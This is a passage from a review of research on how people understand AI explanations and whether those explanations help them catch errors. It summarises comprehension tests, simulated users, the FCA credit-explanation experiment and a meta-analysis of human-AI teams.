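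Such experiments are now cheap. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces an AI agent that finds odd behaviour and investigates it with 5 to 15 prompt edits, for about $1 to $2 a time. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30, which suggests that the original names had caused them.

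Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another AI predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. For now, a developer who doubts a stated reason will learn more by editing the prompt and running the model again than by using these tools.

### Simulated users

Some researchers also simulate the person reading the explanation. Nofshin and colleagues' system, XAIsim2real, uses a very simple machine-learning model as the reader. The model learns from ten examples to do a task with the help of an explanation, then does the task on new cases. One version uses only the two largest attributions, to imitate a reader who is short of time.

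The simulations predicted 17 differences between types of explanation, and the researchers tested these predictions on 156 people diagnosing imaginary aliens. Only 7 held. The simulations correctly predicted that the most faithful explanations would work best for checking whether a decision had used a forbidden input, but all five predictions about people under time pressure failed. However, each group had only about ten people, so the study could easily have missed real differences, and none of the differences it found were in the opposite direction to the predictions. Among the better-performing half of participants, 13 of the 17 predictions held, but developers cannot limit their users to capable people.

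Later work mostly replaced the simple reader with a language model. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a human study of two kinds of explanation. The best models reproduced six of the study's nine statistical results, including all those about predicting the AI's output, but did badly on those about how confident people felt.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reports the largest comparison, which tested 14 models on adapted versions of five human studies. It measured how closely the models' rankings of explanations matched people's, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (identical order). The average was 0.65. The models did best at predicting which explanations would make people want to watch a recommended film (0.76). Like people, the models were less willing to follow loan advice that demanded bigger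 changes, though some showed this tendency only weakly.

They were less reliable on a study in which 70 healthcare professionals had used explanations to improve a model's training data. The average score was 0.57, and two recent Claude models scored −0.5. Three of the five studies compared only three types of explanation. An average of 0.57 on such a study is weak evidence, because half of all random orderings of three types would score 0.5 or better.

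Simulated users are worse at predicting how many people will rely on an AI. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, used models to repeat a study in which people saw the start of an AI's answer and decided whether to use it or look the answer up. When the AI sounded confident on college mathematics, 90% of people relied on it, but one model playing the user did so only 5% of the time. The best model's predictions were off by 22.5 percentage points on average, compared with 27.2 for guessing the overall human average every time. The study used older open models and did not involve explanations.

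Language models are also poor at predicting individual answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a language model's yes/no predictions matched those of human participants about 60% of the time, when coin flips would match about half. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that in general surveys, models given a person's demographics predicted that person's answers no better than simple baselines did.

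A simulated user can also succeed without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, using test sets in which half of those outputs were wrong. On several datasets, simulators given no explanations or examples still scored above 70%, apparently because they tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier. One method explained the category "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" and another with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", yet both methods scored the same.

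Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_1" was supposed to force the simulators to use the explanations, but a fake explanation that only revealed the hidden names beat every real method. Poché and colleagues recommend including that fake as a baseline, along with extra cases where the classifier is wrong and several different simulators. Kenny and colleagues also recommend a condition with no explanation, and would use simulated users to shortlist explanations for testing on people.

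## Testing whether people understand an explanation

A comprehension test checks what people believe after reading an explanation. Researchers mainly use six instruments, applied here to the refused German loan. The rating item comes from published studies, and the other items are illustrations.

| Instrument | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Think-aloud interview | "Please say whatever goes through your mind as you read this letter and decide what to do next." |
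| Teach-back | "A friend asks why the bank refused you. What would you tell them?" |
| Comprehension quiz | "According to this explanation, which factor raised your risk the most?" |
| Forward simulation | "Another applicant wants a 12-month loan and has 500 DM in their account. Will the system accept or refuse them?" |
| Counterfactual simulation | "The system refused you. Would it still refuse you if you asked for 24 months instead of 48?" |
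| Rating scale | "This explanation is easy to understand", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) |

In think-aloud interviews and teach-back, readers answer in their own words, which can reveal misreadings that nobody expected. These methods are slow because someone has to run each session and classify the answers. Quizzes and simulations have right answers, and a developer can give them to hundreds of people online.

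Quiz answers are checked against the explanation. In a simulation, people predict the system's output, and their predictions are checked against what it actually produces. A simulation therefore tests the explanation as well as the reader, because someone who perfectly understands an inaccurate explanation may still predict the wrong output. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) distinguishes predictions that match the AI from predictions that match a simplified model used to explain it.

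Rating scales measure only how people feel about an explanation. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) had 166 people rate explanations of why a system had labelled a review as fake. Paragraphs from a language model scored higher than highlighted words on understandability, trust and persuasiveness, among other scales, but those ratings cannot show whether the readers understood the system correctly.

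Some researchers combine a quiz with think-aloud sessions. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) quizzed 240 people on diagrams of cause and effect that came with either a plain description or a story. The story made readers feel more present in the situation, but the main analysis could not rule out a large effect on their scores in either direction. In separate think-aloud sessions, 24 people mostly worked from the diagram and turned to the text when they were unsure which way an effect ran, which the quiz could not have shown.

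### Questions the explanation cannot answer

Most quizzes cover only what an explanation shows. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) also included statements that the explanation could neither confirm nor refute. They showed 200 people in Britain four kinds of explanation of a model that predicts disease risk. For each kind, participants judged one answerable and one unanswerable statement as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation".

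One chart ranked seven health measurements by their overall importance to the model. Readers could confirm that glucose mattered most, but they could not tell whether a higher insulin level would raise the predicted risk, because the chart did not show the direction of any effect.

Participants correctly judged 68% of the answerable statements about that kind of chart and 53% of those about counterfactuals. On the unanswerable statements, participants did best with counterfactuals, but still only 39% recognised that they could not tell. Random guessing among the three options would give 33%. The models were simple enough for every explanation to be exactly faithful, so the mistakes came from how people read the explanations.

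Xuan and colleagues' 2023 paper concludes that the explanations easiest to understand are also the most likely to mislead. Its evidence is mixed. People read too much into the two easiest kinds more often than into counterfactuals, but not clearly more often than into a printout of the model itself, which was the hardest kind to understand.

A developer can write unanswerable questions for any explanation. Take the German applicant's feature attribution, in which the 48-month loan counted most against them. Each of these questions offers "yes", "no" and "cannot tell from this explanation", and the third option is always right:

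1. Would asking for 36 months instead of 48 lower your estimated risk? (The attribution describes the effect of 48 months, not of any other length.)
2. Is the length of the loan the most important factor for other applicants too? (The attribution covers only this applicant.)
3. Would the bank accept you if your balance rose above 200 DM and nothing else changed? (The attribution does not show what the new risk would be.)

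The quiz also needs questions that people can answer from the attribution, such as whether the credit history counted for or against the applicant. Otherwise, someone could get full marks by choosing "cannot tell" every time. For the same reason, the tester should report scores for the two kinds of question separately.

A test of understanding needs a separate answer key for each kind of explanation. A user who reads a counterfactual stating that the bank would have accepted an 18-month loan can answer a question about the outcome of an 18-month loan, but not one about which factor counted most in the decision.

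### Correcting a misreading

The nine interviews in *Explanation Navigator* show how people come to invent answers. Xuan and colleagues recruited people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. The researchers told participants about Alex, who wanted a higher credit limit but had scored 31 when he needed 50. Participants saw three explanations: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and a set of curves, each showing how Alex's score would change if one factor changed and the others stayed the same.

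For each explanation, the interviewer asked which three factors had mattered most, whether a given factor had helped or hurt Alex, whether increasing it would raise his score, and what he could change to reach 50. None of the three explanations answers all four questions. Participants generally read correctly what was there, and filled the gaps with rules of their own:

- All nine judged the importance of factors from the slope or shape of the curves. One noticed that the curve for on-time payments was the steepest and concluded that this factor had "affected the current result the most". A steep curve shows what would happen if the rate changed, not how much the current rate had contributed.
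- Seven assumed that the factors named in the counterfactual were the most important ones.
- Four used the SHAP chart to predict what changing a factor would do. One of them reasoned that the factors counting against Alex must be too low and needed to increase.

The interviewer then showed participants a dashboard with all three explanations, which together were enough to answer every question. People tended to settle on the explanation they found most intuitive and use it for everything. If another explanation seemed to agree, they took that as confirmation. Some ignored explanations they couldn't reconcile with what they already believed.

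An ordinary chatbot did not reliably help either. It answered each question with a suitable explanation, but it did not tell people why the earlier explanation could not answer that question. One participant read about the SHAP chart and still insisted on judging importance from the curves.

Research on teaching suggests that people give up a misconception more readily when someone tells them why it is wrong and also supplies the right answer. Xuan and colleagues built the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that does both, in four steps:

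1. It works out what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on screen can answer that, using a written list of what each kind of explanation can and cannot show.
3. If the explanation cannot answer the question, the chatbot tells the user so and gives the reason.
4. It then displays an explanation that does contain the answer.

The language model GPT-5.1 handles the conversation, and conventional software computes the charts. The model chose the right tool for 83 of the 100 user questions that the researchers checked.

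They tested the Navigator online with 316 people, who saw either SHAP charts or curves. One group saw only the charts, with a short note on what they showed. A second group also used a chatbot that stopped after step 3, and a third used the full Navigator. After looking at two sample applicants, everyone took a ten-question quiz on two new ones, without the chatbot. The right answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". These are the shares of those questions that people got right:

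| | Chart only | Chatbot that states limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The full Navigator raised the score by 37 percentage points for SHAP charts and 44 for curves. Stating the limits accounted for 21 of those points for SHAP charts and 18 for curves, and showing people where to find the answer added the rest.

People often avoid "cannot tell" because they expect quiz questions to have an answer. The instructions here asked participants to indicate whether the chart gave enough information, but those who saw only the chart still did very badly. The chatbots encouraged people to explore what a chart could not show, which might simply have taught them to choose "cannot tell" more often. That should have lowered their scores on the answerable questions, but with the full Navigator those scores rose from 67.6%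 to 80.4% for SHAP charts and by 13.4 points for curves.

Real applicants may benefit less than the participants, who had to ask at least five questions about each sample applicant and took the quiz straight afterwards. Even with the full Navigator, participants missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. A lender that sends letters could print the most commonly misunderstood limit beside the reasons, but the experiment did not test printed text.

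Ratings alone would not have shown most of the improvement. The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations to understand. People whose chatbot only stated the limits understood the SHAP chart better than people without a chatbot, but rated it as less detailed.

In the chatbot logs, 77.5% of the questions people asked could not be answered from the charts. For SHAP charts, the most common question unanswerable from the chart was what the applicant could do to improve the outcome. A developer who sees this in a test knows what to add to the explanation.

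### Experts misread charts too

Data scientists also misread explanations, even ones from tools made for them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use either SHAP or a simpler type of model that comes with its own charts. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the age chart. Only four of the 11 raised any doubt about the spike. One participant was not sure why being 38 should matter so much, but accepted that it did because the chart clearly showed it.

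The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience and asked them to describe what the charts' axes meant, which is a written form of teach-back. Only 5.6% accurately described the score axis on charts of a single prediction, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. The survey also included a quiz question about the third most important factor, which someone can answer by finding the third bar without knowing what the bars measure.

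About half the participants saw charts with the factor names rearranged so that the least important factors appeared most important. This lowered their confidence in the model, but they were not measurably less willing to deploy it.

People who were more confident that they understood the charts also answered more of Kaur and colleagues' quiz questions correctly (r = 0.49). The same was true of answerable statements in the 2023 experiment on disease risk. For unanswerable ones, people who wrongly chose "true" or "false" tended to be more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. Confidence ratings can therefore help a developer judge whether people can read a chart, but not whether they read too much into it.

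A later experiment suggested that explanation tools can leave experts worse off. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. Those who had static charts from an explanation tool spent about a fifth as long on the task as those without a tool, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem. The researchers suggest that people found an answer in the charts that seemed good enough, so they stopped looking.

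### Predicting the system's output

Simulation tests look simple, but people can do well on them without learning anything from the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, identified several ways this can happen and designed a test to prevent them. Their forward simulation has four stages:

1. People study 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations.
2. They predict the model's outputs for new cases.
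3. They study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new cases again.

Any improvement between stages 2 and 4 should come from the explanations, although a second look at the examples may also help. The new cases come without explanations because some methods reveal the model's answer. LIME, for example, displays the model's predicted probability. The model is wrong on half of the cases, so people cannot predict its output reliably just by working out the true answer. They have to answer every question, because a method could look better than it is if people skipped the hard cases.

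Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed testing counterfactual simulation by asking people to edit a case until the model's output changed. Hase and Bansal instead showed people a case that had already been edited and asked them to predict the model's output for it, which is easier to do on a large scale. Half the edits changed the output.

Researchers tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates who had studied computer science or statistics. The models predicted whether film reviews were positive and whether people earned more than $50,000. LIME made participants better at predicting the income model's output, raising their accuracy by 11 percentage points from a baseline of about 71%. A method that compares each case with a typical example improved their accuracy at predicting how a model's output would change when the input changed (counterfactual simulation) by 9.5 points. No other result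 was statistically significant. The researchers made 20 overlapping comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20, so these two results are uncertain. With so few participants, the study could also have missed real benefits.

People's ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. For film-review explanations, a rating of 5 out of 7 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction.

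Simulation tests can lead people to make out-of-scope inferences by asking them to predict outputs for inputs that an explanation doesn't cover. In one example, the model judged this review positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." After the review was edited to "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", the model's output became negative. Only 7 of 13 predictions were right after people saw an explanation. One method had explained the first output with only the word "bittersweet". That rule applies only to reviews containing the word, so it couldn't help people predict the output for the edited review. The correct response would have been "cannot tell", but a simulation test that forces a prediction doesn't offer that option.

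*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated the forward test with software in place of people. The ranking matched the human results, with LIME first, a rule-based method second and no explanation last. But with LIME the software was right 94 to 100% of the time and people only 82%, so the software's accuracy was a poor guide to how well a person would do. Researchers now use simulation for language models too. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare attributions put into words with the models' own explanations of their answers.

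### Why good scores may not carry over

People have to pay attention to the explanation in a simulation test, but they can ignore it in real work. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this difference changes the results. The researchers used an AI that assessed whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a given percentage, and they set it to be right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

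In the proxy task, the researchers told 183 people the true fat content and asked them to predict the AI's answer. In what the researchers called the actual task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and explanations. These are the main results:

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
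| Proxy task: preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Actual task: preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Actual task: error detection rate | 63% | 48% |

The proxy task did not show that one explanation would be better for catching the AI's errors. People doing the proxy task preferred the similar plates, while people doing the actual task preferred the list of ingredients, although they caught fewer errors with it. When the AI was right, people doing the actual task did about equally well with either explanation (78% with similar plates and 81% with ingredients), and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. The proxy preference happened to favour the explanation that was better for catching errors, but a developer would have had no way of knowing which preference to trust.

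Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They think checking a list of ingredients takes more effort, so people doing the actual task tended to accept the AI's answer instead. The pictures may also have made errors easier to see. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and it displayed pictures of similar plates just below the photo. The study compared only two explanations, and its "actual" task was an online exercise for paid volunteers, so it does not show how often proxy tasks mislead in professional work.

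Think-aloud interviews may have a similar problem. The researchers asked 11 people to describe their thoughts while doing the actual task. Eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the proxy task. With so few people, this could be chance, but talking about an explanation may make people think about it more carefully. If so, interviews will underestimate how often users skim or ignore explanations.

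### Finding specific misreadings

These results are a good reason not to use comprehension scores to predict whether an explanation will improve decisions, but comprehension tests can still find particular false beliefs. Suppose 40% of readers wrongly conclude from a refusal letter that a higher balance would get them the loan. The letter is misleading even if readers score well on average, and the developer knows which sentence to rewrite.

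Comprehension tests are especially useful for decision subjects. A loan officer makes many decisions a day, so a developer can measure whether explanations improve those decisions. A refused applicant may spend two years saving before applying again, and few developers can wait that long for a result. The best early evidence available is what the applicant plans to do after reading the refusal letter. A British experiment on credit explanations included comprehension questions. Drug companies test medicine leaflets by asking readers to find and explain information in them.

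The tests are also cheap. Participants' pay came to about £550 for the 2023 experiment and about $1,950 for the online test of the Navigator, not counting platform fees or the researchers' time. Participants in both came from an online panel, which is convenient but may not represent people who have just been refused a loan. A lender would learn more by testing explanations with its own past applicants.

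A few interviews are enough to find common misreadings. If a share p of readers misunderstand something, and the questions would bring it out, the chance that at least one of n interviews reveals it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With nine interviews, as in the Navigator study, the chance of interviewing at least one person who has a particular misreading is 97% if one reader in three shares it, but only 37% if one in 20 does. The developer can then turn each misreading the interviews reveal into a quiz question and ask a few hundred people, to find out how common it is. After rewriting the explanation, the developer has to quiz new readers, because the first group has already seen the questions.

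## Experiments on whether explanations help lay people catch errors

Researchers can directly test whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes by planting some mistakes and counting how many people notice. They show randomly assigned groups the same decisions with different explanations, so a large difference between groups must come from the explanations. In a British experiment of this kind on credit decisions, people who saw more about how the algorithm worked missed more of its errors.

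### The British credit experiment

For *Credit where credit is due* (2025), Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues recruited 8,860 adults through an online panel, enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points between groups. Four of the six authors worked at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK lenders, and two at the University of Warwick.

Each participant judged five credit card applications. They imagined being the applicant, read a profile they had to treat as accurate, and read the lender's message, which gave the decision and an explanation. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors. Participants could accept the decision, challenge it or say they didn't know, and they earned money for every correct judgement.

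Each group saw one of four explanations throughout:

- The data list showed six facts about the applicant, such as income and late payments, each beside its source and the average for past applicants. It did not show which facts the algorithm had used.
- The factor list showed only the facts the algorithm had used, how important each one was, and whether it had raised or lowered the chance of approval.
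- The combined explanation was the factor list with the averages and sources added.
- The combined explanation with a rule also gave the exact condition behind the decision. For example, the algorithm refused anyone whose number of recent debt collection accounts was "greater than 0.5".

The algorithm had correctly accepted one applicant and correctly refused another. The other three decisions were refusals that the researchers had designed to be wrong:

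- Wrong input: the profile showed no debt collection account, but the lender's message listed one. Anyone who compared the two could catch this.
- Too much weight on one fact: the algorithm refused someone who earned £180,000, had no late payments and was using 11% of their credit limit, because of a single debt collection account.
- An ignored fact: the algorithm refused someone without considering their income of £280,000. This applicant had one late payment, had paid off 2% of their credit and was using 80% of their limit.

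The table gives the results for the data list, then the differences from it in percentage points.

| | Data list | Factor list | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Accepted the correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Accepted the correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Challenged the wrong input | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
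| Challenged too much weight on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the ignored fact | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Thought they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Across the three wrong decisions, people caught the error an average of 73% of the time with the data list and 61% with the rule. The data list worked best, but the people who saw it were the least likely to feel well informed or confident, so a lender that only surveyed its customers would have dropped it.

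A comprehension quiz would not have settled the matter either, because results varied by question. Participants who saw which factors mattered were 16 to 18 points better at picking the change most likely to get an application accepted. Another question required them to recognise that the algorithm only flagged risky applications for staff to review. The lender's message explained this, but only 46% of the data-list group answered correctly, and 34% of those who also saw the rule. The rule ended with the words "then Reject the application", which may have made the process sound automatic.

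The lender's message also warned that it would reconsider a decision only if the applicant gave a valid reason. Someone who challenges an error for the wrong reason may therefore get nowhere. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports which reasons people chose from a list after challenging a decision. Multiplying those figures by the shares who challenged gives the proportion of participants who both challenged a wrong decision and correctly identified the error:

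- For the wrong input, it was about 64% with the data list and 73 to 76% with the other explanations.
- For the ignored fact, it was about 31% with the data list and 14 to 16% with the others.

Both effects are more important than they appear from the headline figures. The fuller explanations worked clearly better when the error was in the applicant's data, but they halved the share of people who could have made a good case about the ignored income. For the third error, most challengers chose as their reason that the algorithm had ignored relevant information, which is nearly the same complaint.

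### Why more detail may have hurt

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses, which they call speculative. One is that errors are harder to spot among more information. In the case with the wrong input, the data list had six rows and the other explanations had one, so the false entry stood out less in the data list.

The other is that people who see an algorithm's logic check whether it followed its rule and forget to ask whether the rule makes sense. For example, an applicant with one debt collection account can confirm that the algorithm correctly applied its rule of refusing everyone with such an account, but overlook that a salary of £180,000 might be a good reason to make an exception.

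The amount of information cannot explain the result for that applicant, because the factor list again had only one row and people still did worse with it than with six. The second hypothesis fits better, and it also fits the cleanest comparison in the experiment, between two versions of the combined explanation that differed only in whether they included the rule. Adding the rule cut detection by 12 points for the applicant with one debt collection account and by 5 points for the one whose income the algorithm had ignored.

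The other falls may have happened simply because the explanations left out the applicant's income, rather than because they described how the algorithm used the remaining facts. Everyone had seen the income in the profile, but only the data list repeated it in the lender's message, where £280,000 appeared beside an average of £43,166. People with the other explanations had to notice for themselves that it was missing from the message. An explanation that listed all six facts and marked the ones the algorithm had used could separate these two causes. The experiment did not include one, but it would be sensible for a lender to test it.

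### Weak points in the design

No group judged the decisions without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the four explanations is better than none. Belton and colleagues thought such a group would be uninformative because its members would know nothing about how the lender had decided. They were right about the wrong input, which appeared only in the explanation. But people could have judged the other two errors from the profile and the decision alone, and their answers would have shown whether the data list helped or only did less harm than the other explanations.

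It is also debatable whether those two decisions were wrong. The researchers built a simple model from real credit files to predict who would miss a payment within 12 months, and they labelled a decision wrong if it did not match the prediction. Someone who accepted the refusal of a high earner with a late payment and almost no credit paid off may have been cautious rather than careless. The 51% therefore partly measures how many people shared the researchers' view of who deserves credit. The groups can still be compared, since they all judged the same applicants, but it remains unclear whether the rule kept people from noticing an error or persuaded them that the lender's decision was reasonable.

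Each kind of error appeared in only one application, so the results may depend on details of that application. Four of the five decisions were refusals, and three of those were wrong, so someone who challenged every refusal would have scored 80%, almost as high as the best group's score. Few people did this, since about 94% accepted the correct refusal, but the possibility makes the overall score a poor guide, and the results for each error are more informative.

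Nobody in the experiment had really been refused credit. Real applicants know their own finances and have a strong motive to look for mistakes, so they might catch more errors. They might also challenge every refusal because they have little to lose. Belton and colleagues caution that lenders may not make or present decisions as the experiment did. They recommend testing explanations in context and measuring what people decide as well as what they think of the explanation. FCA rules already require firms to test some of their communications with consumers.

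### Earlier experiments with simpler systems

The FCA result had precedents. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Some saw the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The formula greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and the researchers measured how far people corrected the error.

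They ran four experiments:

1. People who saw the formula corrected the price of this apartment less than people who saw only the prediction. Yet those who saw a version with just two factors were the best at predicting the formula's output.
2. The result was the same after the researchers divided the New York prices by ten, to match what homes cost elsewhere in the United States.
3. Participants wrote down their own estimates before they learned about the formula. This time, seeing the formula did not make them any worse at correcting it.
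4. Some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more, and the formula no longer made a clear difference. Without the warning, it again made people worse.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers in the formula distracted people from what was unusual about the apartment. The third and fourth experiments suggest two simple remedies, asking people for their own judgement first and flagging unusual cases. Flagging is harder in a real product, because the researchers knew which apartments were unusual, while a developer would have to detect them automatically.

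Unlike the FCA study, the first two experiments also had a group without a model. On ordinary apartments, having the model made people more accurate, though they would have done even better by copying its predictions. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without the model were more accurate than people with it.

Some earlier studies had reported that explanations improved decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of them the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people could improve just by deferring to it.

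Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Other groups also saw highlighted words or, for the law-school questions, short written arguments.

The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence score, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. On beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to help when the answer was right and hurt when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. People still liked the explanations.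 For beer reviews, 57% found the AI useful when they saw only its confidence, and 70% did with the best explanations, which a person had written.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5 points more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot these errors unaided, and everyone saw the right answer after each review. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI fail on easy cases and became wary of it, even when its explanations were convincing.

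They also tried explanations that gave reasons for both answers when the AI was unsure. People became less likely to agree with the AI in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. To benefit from doubting the AI, they still had to work out the right answer themselves.

Neither of these experiments involved explanations that someone had designed to deceive. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model that used race and gender to predict which defendants would flee or reoffend on bail. They had first asked 47 law students which facts such a model should use, and race and gender were the clearest choices to leave out. Then they asked 41 of the students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model itself or one of three summaries of it:

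| What the student saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9% |
| A summary that included race and gender | 10% |
| A summary that left them out | 70% |
| A summary that left them out and added facts the students wanted, such as missed court dates | 88% |

All three summaries matched the model's predictions at least 97% of the time, so a check that only compares predictions would have passed even the most misleading one. A summary can match the model this closely without mentioning race or gender because other facts about defendants correlate with both.

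Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. The students judged the model as a whole and did not look for mistakes in individual cases, so the experiment shows that an explanation can hide an objectionable reason but does not measure how often people would overlook a wrong decision. Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students question the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that a reader who can ask for the missing information is harder to fool than one who receives a fixed summary.

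### Pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. For each result, it compared people working with an AI to people alone, and to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. It measured each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

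| | With explanations (142 results) | Without (228 results) |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

People usually did better with AI advice than without it, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. The gap between −0.25 and −0.21 is tiny, equivalent to less than half a percentage point if people's scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

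This comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment because the studies with explanations also differed from the others in their tasks, participants and AI systems, any of which could mask a benefit or a harm. Vaccaro and colleagues recorded only whether an explanation was present, so a few highlighted words counted the same as a proof that people can check. They also measured overall performance, which would show no effect if explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt equally when it was wrong, as in some of Bansal and colleagues' results.

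The results also varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation in the second comparison reflects real differences between results rather than chance. The standard deviation of the true effects was about 1.1, nearly five times the average effect. With this much variation, a developer cannot use the average to predict what a particular explanation will do in a particular product.

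Whether people or the AI were more accurate alone was a better predictor of how well they did together. When people were more accurate, the combination usually beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment in the analysis used an AI that was 73% accurate at each of two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in pictures. People were right about the reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, and right about the birds 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

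They suggest that researchers may wish to focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work. That is reasonable advice for anyone seeking better average performance. But a lender that must give customers reasons still needs to know which form of explanation will do the least harm, which can't be learned from an average over all forms.

### When explanations did help

In the FCA experiment, the fuller explanations were most useful when the error was a false entry that participants could compare with their own profile, without knowing anything about credit scoring. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. The pictures of similar plates that helped participants in Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment also fit this argument.

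Difficult tasks leave more room for improvement, but gains on them can be hard to interpret. In the fake-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, random highlights had helped nearly as much as real ones. All three kinds of explanation improved people's accuracy, but none brought it close to the best achievable.

An explanation can also improve one kind of decision without raising overall accuracy. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations of how fair an AI's parole predictions were. Participants were right about 60% of the time whether they worked alone, with the AI, or with the AI and the explanations. But when they saw the explanations, their decisions to deny parole were right more often than in the other two conditions, and gaps in accuracy between races and between sexes narrowed. The explanations had also used the share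 of predictions to deny parole that prove right as their measure. A developer who knows which mistake matters most can design the explanation around it, but then has to measure that mistake separately from overall accuracy.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found no sign that explanations helped people recover from an AI's errors. It recorded people's answers after they saw the AI's prediction and again after they saw its explanation. When the prediction was wrong, accuracy was 34% both before and after the explanation. When the prediction was right, accuracy fell from 65% to 62%. The study was small, and its confidence interval is wide enough to include a substantial benefit or harm.

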